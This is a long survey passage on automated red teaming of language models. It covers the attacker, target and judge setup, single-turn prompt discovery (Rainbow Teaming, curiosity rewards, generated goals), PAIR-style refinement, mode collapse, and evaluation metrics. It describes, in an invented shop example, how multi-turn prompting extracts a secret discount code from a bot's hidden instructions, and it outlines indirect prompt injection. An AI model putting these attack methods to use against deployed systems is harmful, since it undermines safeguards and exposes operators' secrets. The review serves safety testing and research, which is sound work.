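# Automated red teaming of language models: single-turn prompt discovery and goal-driven multi-turn attacks

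## What automated red teaming does and how the two approaches differ

Automated red teaming uses software, usually a language model, to search for inputs that make another model behave unsafely. The name comes from military and security exercises in which a "red team" plays the adversary against its own side. Language model developers adopted the practice because they cannot predict everything users will type, or work out from the training process how a model will reply. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. A developer who finds such a failure before release can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or put a filter in front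 of it.

Safety training has made these failures rarer, but very unevenly across models. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report results for 1,849 prompts that ask for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) broke the rules on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1%. A score that low could mean that the model is safe or that the prompts are too weak to expose its failures. To find out which, a developer needs an attacker that adapts to the model being tested.

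### From crowdworkers to software

People carried out the first red-teaming attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to get an Anthropic assistant to say harmful things. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Most conversations lasted one to four exchanges. The project gathered 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply people prefer. The other types of model showed no trend with size.

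The same project shows why researchers wanted to automate the work. About 50 of some 300 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a stock sentence and changed a word or two each time, because they earned more by finishing more tasks. The data also lacked entire kinds of attack. The project found none that exploited the models' ability to write programs, although part of their training data was Python code, and none of the role-play attacks that had worked in Anthropic's informal tests. Raters also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 on a plain yes or no.

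Experts bring knowledge that crowdworkers lack, but they cost more. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* says that specialists need 100 hours or more to probe a model in a single dangerous field, and calls repeatable automated tests an important objective of the work. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HarmBench*, a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, that even skilled people cannot explore the full range of situations a model may meet.

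For some years the advantage of automated red teaming was volume, while human testers remained more skilled. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025), a survey, cited evidence that human panels were far better than the automated methods tested beside them at finding attacks spread over a conversation. That has since changed in at least one well-studied setting. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company had met its February goal of having an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty together. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a bug bounty pays outsiders who find one. The comparison used classifiers that screen for biological weapons content. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*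 (2026), a Chinese press report on the system, human testers in one such bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions. The automated system, Anvil, found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers in 23 of 24 biology test combinations and tied in the last. Companies still pay human testers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new competition with $300,000 in prizes.

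### Attacker, target and judge

Almost every automated method has the same three parts. The attacker is the model that writes the adversarial messages, the target is the model under test, and the judge is the model or rule that decides whether a reply counts as unsafe.

In an invented example, an online shop runs an assistant bot whose hidden instructions contain a staff discount code and an order to keep it private. The shop wants to know whether a customer could get the code out, so it gives a second language model, the attacker, a written goal of doing so. The judge here can be just a few lines of software that check whether the code's characters appear in a reply.

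In the single-turn version, the attacker writes one message, perhaps posing as a colleague who is testing the checkout page. The judge then checks the bot's answer. If it contains the code, the search stops and the shop has a specific failure to fix. If not, the attacker receives its own message, the bot's answer and the verdict, and writes a different message, which goes to the bot in a new chat.

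In the four-turn version, the attacker first asks which promotions the shop is running, then how staff purchases work. In the third turn, the attacker asks the bot to draft a notice to employees about their discount, and in the fourth, to fill in the blank where the code should go. Only the last request is for private information, and it would make no sense without the draft.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method that refines one prompt in a four-step loop: generate an attack, collect the reply, score it, and pass all three back to the attacker if the score is zero. Perez and colleagues had earlier used a simpler method, which had no feedback in its basic form. One model wrote many questions, the target answered them, and a classifier picked out the bad answers. This judge could be a trained detector of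 offensive text or a short program that looked for a social security number. Most harms can't be detected by searching for a pattern like that, so the judge is usually another model, which also makes mistakes.

### What the attacker can see, and what researchers count

An attack is black-box if the attacker can only send messages and read replies. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test bed for multi-turn attacks, specifies that a black-box attacker cannot access the model's parameters, internal states, output probabilities, safety classifiers or hidden instructions. A white-box attack can use the model's internals, typically to calculate which small changes to a prompt would make an unsafe reply more likely. Some authors use the terms "closed-box" and "open-box" instead. Customers of a commercial chatbot have black-box access, and so do most of the attackers in this literature.

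A turn is one attacker message and the target's reply within the same conversation. An attempt is one try at an attack, whether that is a single prompt or a whole conversation. A query is any message to the target, and the query budget is the total number the attacker may send, including retries and restarts. In the shop example, the single prompt uses one turn, one attempt and one query, while the conversation uses four turns, one attempt and four queries. If the attacker runs the whole conversation three more times, it has used four attempts and sixteen queries.

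The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals, prompts or conversations that the judge counts as successful. Researchers differ over which of these to count. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, divide successful probes by all probes. Mazeika and colleagues compute, for each behaviour, the share of test prompts that elicit it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the word "attack" is misleading because the rates in jailbreak research reflect the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked.

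Counting success by prompt and by goal can give very different rates. Suppose the shop sets ten goals and the attacker sends twenty prompts for each. If twelve of the 200 prompts work, and together they meet four of the goals, the success rate is 6% by prompt and 40% by goal.

ASR@k makes the number of tries explicit. It is the share of goals for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a formula that comes to this:

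$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Here *n* is the number of goals, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks any of the *k* attempts at goal *i* as successful and 0 otherwise. The 40% in the shop example is therefore an ASR@20.

Papers also score conversations differently. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes the usual convention as counting a whole conversation as one attempt and judging only the final reply. It also defines a rate that treats every turn as a separate attempt. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) counts a conversation as successful if any reply is unsafe. It allows five turns per conversation, so its ASR@10 covers up to fifty messages per goal.

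### Two choices inside one contrast

Researchers commonly divide automated red teaming into two approaches, which Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026) describe in *FERRET*. Prompt discovery starts from a broad risk area, such as fraud or self-harm, and finds prompts that lead to unsafe replies. Goal-driven attacks take a specific goal and pursue it in conversation with the target. Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues criticize prompt discovery for mostly stopping after one message and goal-driven attacks for depending on someone to supply the goals.

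The division describes much published work fairly well, but it combines two choices that a designer can make separately. The designer can give the attacker either a risk area or a fixed goal, and in either case the attacker can send the target a single message or hold a conversation with it.

| | Target sees one message | Target sees a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker gets a risk area** | FLIRT, Rainbow Teaming | FERRET |
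| **Attacker gets a fixed goal** | PAIR, TAP | Crescendo, GOAT |

FLIRT uses its earlier prompts to choose new ones, and Rainbow Teaming fills a grid of risk categories and attack styles with prompts. TAP extends PAIR by branching into several candidate prompts at once. Crescendo escalates gradually from harmless questions, while GOAT chooses among known attack techniques as the conversation develops. FERRET discovers opening messages for a risk area and then continues each into a conversation. Its cell in the table has the fewest entries, but the idea isn't new, since Perez and colleagues were already generating whole dialogues in 2022. Open-source testing frameworks now include Crescendo and TAP, according to *AMT-X* (2026).

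The rows are less distinct than the columns, because a program can write the goals. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an OpenAI method that first assembles a varied set of instructions, each with its own criteria for success, and then trains an attacker on them. Each attack has a fixed goal that no person had to choose. GOAT, a goal-driven system, also ran without specific goals when Mehrabi and colleagues gave it whole safety policies instead, in a comparison with their own system.

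PAIR is in the left-hand column because the target answers each new prompt "without context or history", as Chao and colleagues put it, although PAIR may send dozens of messages before one works. Only the attacker keeps the full record of earlier prompts, replies and scores. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) lists PAIR as single-turn for this reason. Purpura and colleagues instead classify it under multi-turn attacks, as an "iterative attack", but observe that such methods do not rely on a rich history of exchanges with the target.

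The classification matters because it identifies where the weakness lies. If the shop's bot reveals the code on the twentieth draft, a single message caused the failure, and anyone can test that message by pasting it into a new chat. The attacker learned from the nineteen failed drafts, but they could not have affected the bot's response to the twentieth. In the four-turn version, the bot is also responding to its own earlier replies. A filter that reads one message at a time has a fair chance of catching the twentieth draft, but much less chance of flagging a request to complete a staff notice.

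### The two tasks stated formally

Prompt discovery looks for a varied set of prompts with high expected harm. Write *q* for a message, *r* for the reply, *M* for the target and *p* for the attacker's distribution over prompts, that is, how likely it is to write each one. Let *h* be the judge's score for harm. In a general form of the objective that Perez and colleagues use, the task is

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{q\sim p,\; r\sim M(q)}\, h(q,r) \;+\; \lambda\, D(p)$$

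The first term is the average harm of the replies that the attacker's prompts produce. *D* measures how varied the prompts are, and λ sets the weight given to variety. Without *D*, the best possible attacker would repeat the single most harmful prompt, and trained attackers do tend towards such repetition, which is known as mode collapse. Researchers have not settled on one form for *D*. Perez and colleagues penalise the attacker for moving too far from the model it started as. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reviews other methods, including rewards for prompts unlike earlier ones and archives that keep many kinds of successful prompts.

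A goal-driven attack looks for a sequence of messages whose outcome meets one goal *g*. Adapting the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the task is to

$$\text{find } q_1,\dots,q_T \;\text{ such that }\; J(H_T, g) = 1, \quad r_t \sim M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where $H_t$ is the conversation up to and including turn *t*, $H_0$ is empty and *J* is the judge. With *T* = 1 this becomes the problem that PAIR addresses. Only the outcome counts, so every reply before the last may be harmless. Replies also involve chance, and a sequence that works today may fail tomorrow, which is one reason for reporting ASR@k.

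PAIR stops as soon as the judge accepts a reply, because one success meets its goal. Prompt discovery has no natural stopping point. Even after ten thousand successes, a developer may not know whether the attacker has missed some other kind of prompt in the risk area.

### Where the supporters disagree

One dispute is over who should supply the goals. Those who favour discovery say that developers who write the goals test only for dangers they already have in mind, and the absence of code attacks from Ganguli and colleagues' data shows how easily people overlook a whole category. But a broad search depends on the quality of its harm score, and it can find thousands of mild failures without finding a serious one. A written goal at least specifies what counts as serious. Researchers can also seek breadth with written goals, as Mazeika and colleagues did by writing out 510 harmful behaviours.

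Researchers also disagree about whether conversation adds anything. Pavlova and colleagues argue that tests should imitate ordinary users, who rephrase a request within the same chat rather than perfect a single prompt. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes how a conversation can divide a harmful request among messages that look innocent one by one, but it also cites work that compresses such conversations into single prompts. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) measures how much of the attacker's earlier side of the conversation can be deleted once the later messages exist. If most of it can be deleted, the conversation was mainly a way of finding a good prompt, and the two columns of the table differ less than they appear to.

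Comparing success rates does not easily settle these arguments because the two approaches use their queries differently. Even within PAIR, the user must choose between many short searches and a few long ones, and Chao and colleagues settled on thirty searches of at most three steps. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of conversational attacks changed substantially once they held turns, retries and judges equal. A developer still has to decide which attacker to prepare for, since a customer with five minutes and a bounty hunter with 430 hours will look for different weaknesses.

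## The case for searching a whole risk area for single prompts

Supporters of prompt discovery believe that many failures are too odd for anyone to write down in advance as an adversarial goal, and that a developer will find them only by searching a whole risk area. For example, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that Claude Sonnet 4 would reminisce about its childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival.

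Supporters also argue that small tests can miss rare failures that will occur in a widely used service. Suppose that one ordinary message in 100,000 produces a dangerous reply. A test of 1,000 messages would miss the problem 99 times out of 100, but a service that handles ten million messages would produce about a hundred such replies. A test of 500,000 similar messages would almost certainly find the problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed that bulk testing can also help predict failures it has not yet found. They estimated how likely each query was to produce a given bad behaviour, and found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

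Single prompts suit testing on this scale because each is independent of the others, so a developer can send thousands at once. The attacking model can also be small. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) used one with 137 million parameters against a target about fifty times larger. A developer can reuse the prompts that work on every later version of the model, whereas the later messages of a recorded conversation respond to answers that a new version may not give.

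### Half a million questions for one chatbot

Perez and colleagues started this line of research by testing a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They also used Gopher to write the questions. A smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, classified each reply as offensive or not. The team compared four ways of producing questions, the last three of which built on questions from the first.

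In zero-shot generation, the attacker received only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, and continued the list. The team sampled until it had 500,000 different questions, which drew 18,444 offensive replies. The 3.7% rate is low, but nobody had written any of the questions by hand.

Few-shot generation added five of these questions to the attacker's instructions as examples. The team chose the examples at random, weighting each question by $e^{h/T}$, where *h* is the classifier's score for the reply and *T* is 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times more likely to be chosen than one whose reply scored 0.1. Offensive replies became more frequent, and the questions stayed about as varied.

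For supervised learning, the team fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had worked, going through them only once to preserve variety. The fine-tuned attacker drew offensive replies about as often as few-shot generation did, but its questions were less varied.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. Here the attacker started from the supervised version and received a higher reward when the classifier gave a reply a higher probability of being offensive. A penalty for drifting from the starting model was meant to keep the questions varied. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what you would do if you were invisible tended to work. This narrowing onto one kind of question is called mode collapse. It makes the 40% much less impressive, because a developer who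 fixes the chatbot's answer to that one question may have dealt with most of the failures.

*No Offense Taken* (2023), a smaller replication, shows the same trade-off. Its zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time, while its best reinforcement-learning attacker drew them 68.91% of the time. Self-BLEU, which measures how many runs of words the prompts share, rose from 37 to 59. Another attacker in the experiment kept nearly all of its variety, but it had barely learned to attack and succeeded only 4.15% of the time.

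Perez and colleagues recommended their varied methods for coverage and their trained ones for imitating a determined adversary. With a stronger penalty, reinforcement learning produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries. The obvious next step was an attacker that could produce difficult and varied questions without manual tuning of the penalty.

### Rewarding the attacker for novelty

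Hong and colleagues blame the collapse on the reward, which gives an attacker with a few working prompts no reason to look for others. The drift penalty does not help much, since an attacker can stay close to its starting point and still repeat itself. They therefore added terms for randomness and novelty. Write *q* for the prompt, *r* for the reply, *h* for the judge's harm score, *p* for the attacker and $p_0$ for the model it started as. Leaving out the instruction that the attacker receives, the objective is

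$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,h(q,r) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) \;-\; \lambda_E \log p(q) \;+\; \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(q) \;+\; \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(q)\Big]$$

The first two terms are the harm score and the drift penalty that Perez and colleagues used. The third is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts that the attacker was less likely to write. Before weighting, the bonus is 0.7 for a prompt with a probability of one half and 6.9 for one with a probability of one in a thousand.

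The last two terms compare the new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written so far in training. $B_{\text{words}}$ is the negative of Self-BLEU, so overlapping phrases lower the reward. $B_{\text{meaning}}$ is the negative of the summed similarity between the new prompt's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and the embeddings of the earlier prompts. Both terms fall as the attacker repeats itself, so a prompt that gets a large bonus the first time gets a smaller one the tenth time.

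The experiments suggest that memory matters more than randomness. Sampling more randomly increased the variety of the attacker's prompts, but far less than the novelty terms did, and the entropy bonus alone had no effect on Self-BLEU. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the full reward also produced more successful prompts than plain reinforcement learning, presumably because an attacker that keeps exploring finds weaknesses that a repetitive one misses.

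Hong and colleagues then attacked Llama 2 7B Chat, which had given no toxic replies on a standard test, and found 196 prompts that the classifier counted as successes. That number is probably too high, since the classifier gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a polite reply about why a language model cannot become a doctor. *DiveR-CT* reports another problem, which is that novelty rewards based on past prompts encourage variety at first but weaken as training continues.

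### An archive with one prompt in each cell

Instead of rewarding variety, a developer can use quality-diversity search, which builds variety into how it stores results. The best-known version, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid with at most one solution in each cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) gives pseudocode for it, in which the program picks a stored solution, changes it, scores the result and works out which cell it belongs to. The program stores the new solution if the cell is empty or if the new solution scores higher than the one already there. A strong solution therefore cannot replace a weaker one in another cell.

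The online shop with the secret discount code could use a small archive of this kind. Suppose that the shop wants to test three risk categories and three attack styles, and that its judge scores harm from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as a success. The table shows the score of each cell's prompt at the start and, if the score changed, after four rounds.

| | Role play | False authority | Misspelling |
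|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff secrets** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 → 0.6 |
| **Refund fraud** | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.6 | empty → 0.3 |
| **Abusive replies** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the first round, the program uses a language model to adapt the role-play prompt about staff secrets to refund fraud. The result scores 0.7 and replaces a prompt that scored 0.2. In the second round, the program rewrites the false-authority prompt about refunds with misspellings. The result scores only 0.3, but the program keeps it because its cell is empty. The third round produces a misspelled prompt for abusive replies that also scores 0.3. The program discards it because the prompt already in that cell scored 0.4. In the fourth round, the program picks the weak prompt from round two and changes its subject from refunds to staff secrets. The new version scores 0.6 and replaces a prompt that scored 0.1.

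The number of successful cells has risen from two of nine (22%) to four of nine (44%), while the best score in the grid is still 0.8. A search that kept only its best prompt would have recorded no progress. It would also have discarded the 0.3 prompt that led to the last success.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this method to language models, using ten risk categories and ten attack styles. In each round, their system picks a stored prompt at random and a destination cell, favoring cells whose prompts are still weak. A "mutator" model rewrites the prompt twice, first for the new risk category and then for the new style. The system discards the result if it is too similar to the original prompt. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge compares the reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell. The system keeps the prompt that produced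 the more unsafe reply.

The judge makes this comparison several times, with the order of the replies swapped, and the majority decides. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparison to scoring partly because a score has a maximum, and no better prompt can replace one that has reached it.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against the Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the hundred prompts that survived, so they don't measure how often a typical attempt succeeded and can't be compared with the 3.7% reported by Perez and colleagues, which covers every question asked.

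Two simpler versions, one that wrote each prompt from scratch and one that adapted prompts only within their own cell, did worse, so borrowing across cells accounts for some of the method's success. But a full grid can still be repetitive. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check, the system reused effective prompts in cell after cell. Success rose to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures overlap among the prompts, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1.

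The grid is also hard to reconcile with the argument that developers do not know what will fail, since someone has to choose its rows and columns. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no grid and groups prompts into "species" by the similarity of their text. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) keeps the grid and labels each cell with an attack strategy and a form of encoding, accepting a smaller search space so that developers can read and sort the results. *T-MAP* (2026) keeps risk category and attack style but applies them to agents, where a prompt succeeds if it leads the agent to take a series of harmful actions with its tools.

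### Writing varied goals first

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel and three colleagues at OpenAI observe that a language model can easily list hundreds of different things an attacker might want, but its first attempts to get them rarely work. Reinforcement learning produces effective attacks but little variety. The researchers therefore generated the goals with plain prompting, then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve them.

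Each goal comes with an example attack and a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the reply urges daily exercise. The attacker makes several attempts at a goal in sequence and sees its earlier attempts each time. Four quantities, multiplied together, make up the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{novelty}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ applies only to the first attempt and keeps it similar to the example, so that attacks on different goals start out different. $R_{\text{novelty}}$ applies from the second attempt on, and equals one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. $R_{\text{length}}$ favours short prompts, because the attacker could otherwise raise its novelty score by adding irrelevant text. Multiplying the terms keeps the attacker from neglecting one aim for another. An attack that scores 0.9 for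 success and 0.1 for novelty would average 0.5, but the product is only 0.09.

The full version of the method also changes what counts as novel. Two attacks with different goals can follow the same pattern, such as asking for a satirical article. Beutel and colleagues find the directions in which the embeddings of the goals differ, remove these from each attack's embedding, and measure similarity on what remains, which should mostly reflect style.

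The team tested GPT-4 Turbo with attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 and trained three attackers with each method. A higher variety figure means the attacks differ more.

| Method | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
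| Generated goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Generated goals clearly improved on plain reinforcement learning. The comparison with curiosity rewards is less certain because the three attackers trained with those rewards differed enormously in success.

The method sits between prompt discovery and goal-driven attacks because every attack has its own goal. But in the jailbreak test, the attacks mostly did not follow their goals. The success rates in the table come from a general moderation classifier. When the team measured success against each attack's own goal, the rate was 15% for single attempts and 3% for repeated ones. The reward allowed this because $R_{\text{success}}$ was the average of the moderation score and the goal score, so an attack that drew any unsafe reply could earn half of it.

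The attackers followed their goals better in a test of indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or other material that the target reads. A goal might be to make the target include a certain link. No general classifier can recognise success at such a task, so the reward measured success only with the yes-or-no question. The trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of cases, compared with 2% for prompting.

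### Mode collapse since 2024

Collapse remains a problem in newer systems. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters on success alone, and updated the target every round to resist the attacks that had worked. To measure the loss of variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours and compared their spread with that of the untrained attacker:

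$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the attacks on behaviour *b* after *u* updates. A ratio of 1 means no loss. After 24 updates, three separate runs had ratios of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, first-attempt success against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Tava stopped once all three runs were below the collapse threshold, so the final figures may slightly overstate the effect, but the three ratios are close.

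The loss of variety also took time to appear. In two of the runs variety rose at first, in one case to 1.66 times its starting level, so someone running a short experiment could have concluded that training made the attacker more inventive. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) connects this to a general pattern in reinforcement learning, in which reasoning models trained on tasks with checkable answers do better than their untrained versions when given a few attempts but worse when given many. If attackers behave the same way, a developer with a large query budget might benefit from keeping an untrained attacker in use.

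The standard remedy is to reward the attacker for being different, but *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, found that attackers satisfy such rewards by rewording a few strategies. It calls this "strategy-level mode collapse". Its system keeps a running record of strategies and rewards attacks that the record does not cover. *CoFiBreak* (2026) found a related flaw in measuring difference by embedding distance, which partly reflects what an attack asks for and not only how it asks. *CoFiBreak* is a method for conversations, but the single-turn rewards of Hong and colleagues use the same kind of distance. A diversity term can also disrupt training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that such a term improved success on unfamiliar tasks in one configuration but made training fail completely in another, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

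Other researchers have replaced the aim of maximising harm. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its harm score. A prompt that scores 0.9 should then appear three times as often as one that scores 0.3, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker would drop the weaker prompt. Earlier versions of this approach needed an estimate of the total score of all possible prompts, which is very hard to obtain, and poor estimates could themselves cause collapse. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing prompts in pairs and minimising

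$$\left[\log\frac{p(q_1)}{p(q_2)} - \log\frac{h(q_1)}{h(q_2)}\right]^2$$

where $h(q)$ is the average harm score of the replies to *q*. The total would appear in both halves of each ratio, so it cancels out. They also give no reward for prompts containing very improbable words, because toxicity classifiers often assign gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3 and the attacker could settle for that. The number of distinct attacks rose from 17 with the earlier version to 134, with a success rate of 92%. *DiveR-CT* had objected to the earlier approach that an attacker can only learn how often to write the kinds of prompt it has already come across, and pairwise comparison does not obviously remove that difficulty.

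*Active Attacks* (2025) keeps the attacker from repeating itself by periodically fine-tuning the target to resist the attacks found so far. Those attacks stop earning a reward, so the attacker has to find others. The paper reports a more than 400-fold gain over earlier methods in cross-attack success, which measures how well one method's prompts work on a model hardened against another's. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the earlier rate must have been below 0.25%, so the size of the gain reflects the weakness of the baseline as much as the strength of the method.

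### Replaying the finds on a later model

Rainbow Teaming shows that a stored collection of prompts can make a model look safer than it is. Samvelyan and colleagues built fifteen archives, with 1,500 prompts in all, against Llama 2 7B Chat. They fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts in twelve archives and then tried the 300 prompts in the other three. The success rate of these prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, with almost no loss of the model's general ability. But when the team ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked.

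Replaying an old prompt can therefore show that a weakness remains, but not that it has been removed, because the developer may only have taught the model to recognise that sort of prompt. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, make this criticism of prompt archives in general. They propose storing an explanation of why each attack worked, along with what would disprove it, and using that explanation to write a new attack for each new case. In tests on coding agents, with one attempt per case, this succeeded 47.0% of the time, against 32.8% for the best method that reused stored attacks or strategies.

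Archives also transfer unevenly between models. On average, prompts were about half as successful against another model as against the one they were found on. Prompts found on Llama 2 worked on Llama 3 57% of the time, but those found on the less robust Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. A developer with several models to test should run the search on the safest one and repeat it after every major round of safety training. Repeating the search is practical because it takes few resources, which is perhaps a better argument for prompt discovery than being able to reuse old prompts indefinitely.

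### Are the prompts shallow or unrealistic?

Some critics, including Mehrabi and colleagues, say that single prompts reveal only surface failures. Supporters answer that failures triggered by one message are the most urgent, since anyone can cause them by accident or copy the prompt from a website.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested their system on the 100 specific harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a standard collection. By one judge's count, it elicited 41 of them with 1,000 prompts, while PAIR, which refines a prompt for one goal, elicited 11 with 2,000 prompts from the same attacker model. By a stricter judge's count, the totals were seven and one. The system outperformed PAIR on both counts, so searching broadly did not prevent it from meeting particular goals.

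The objection that the prompts are unlike real use is harder to answer, and some researchers who work on prompt discovery raise it themselves. Rahn and colleagues, in their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, call fixed tests "too weak" to find rare failures. They call methods that optimise individual prompts "too narrow" because real users are unlikely to type the exact text these methods find.

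Earlier researchers had paid some attention to realism. Perez and colleagues insisted on well-formed questions, whereas white-box attacks often produce strings of nonsense. At most 19% of their trained attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those from human adversaries. Beutel and colleagues penalized length partly on the assumption that ordinary people are more likely to come across short, simple attacks. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) had its attacker write as a particular person. Expert red-teamer personas alone raised the success rate to 16%, a relative gain of about 45% over a quality-diversity baseline. Ordinary-user personas alone lowered it below the baseline, although the prompts were more varied. Greater realism may thus mean fewer successes, and a developer who ranks methods by success rate will tend to choose the less realistic ones.

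Rahn and colleagues respond by searching for categories of prompt. A category is a description in plain language, for example that the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles. One model proposes categories and another writes realistic queries that fit them. The target answers these queries, and a third model scores how badly each answer violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The category's score is the average over sixteen queries, so one oddly worded prompt that happens to work cannot raise it much.

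Category-Level RL and Query-Category Iteration both search for categories of queries that cause failures. Category-Level RL trains the model that proposes categories but not the query writer, so the queries stay natural. Query-Category Iteration trains no model during the search. It keeps the five worst query-answer pairs found so far, asks a strong language model what the queries have in common, and makes that the new category. It then drops some of the category's attributes, tries queries that fit the remaining ones along with some from random categories, and updates the five pairs. Dropping attributes helps show which of them cause the failure.

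With 102,400 queries to the target, both methods found worse categories than random sampling in every setting tested. For religious discrimination by GPT-4.1-Mini, the highest-scoring category scored −1.71 with random sampling, 2.57 with Category-Level RL and 2.82 with Query-Category Iteration. These scores are relative and can't be converted into a failure rate. The individual findings are easier to interpret. When users asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is legal but unofficial, Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested felonies such as insurance fraud. Llama 3.1 8B was much more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when the question was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

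Rahn and colleagues found these surprising examples by adding a filter that gave the lowest score to any query openly asking for bad behaviour. They say that without it, the searches often arrived at queries that looked like ordinary jailbreak attempts. However, their comparison with random sampling used scores without the filter, so it shows that the methods are good at finding categories of queries that elicit bad behaviour, but not how much better than chance they are at finding ones that look innocent.

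A developer would also need to know how often users ask such questions. A category that goes wrong half the time would cause 500 failures in ten million messages if it made up one message in 10,000, but none if nobody asked about it. Rahn and colleagues trained their category and query models on 1.4 million queries from public datasets, so how realistic their results are for a particular product depends on how closely those queries resemble what its users type.

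## The case for attacking a given request with one prompt

A developer who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the last one has to give both the same test. A search across a risk area can't easily provide that, because each run produces a different collection of prompts. Supporters of fixed goals therefore give every attacker and target the same list of harmful requests, written in advance. For each request, the attacker looks for one prompt that gets the target to comply.

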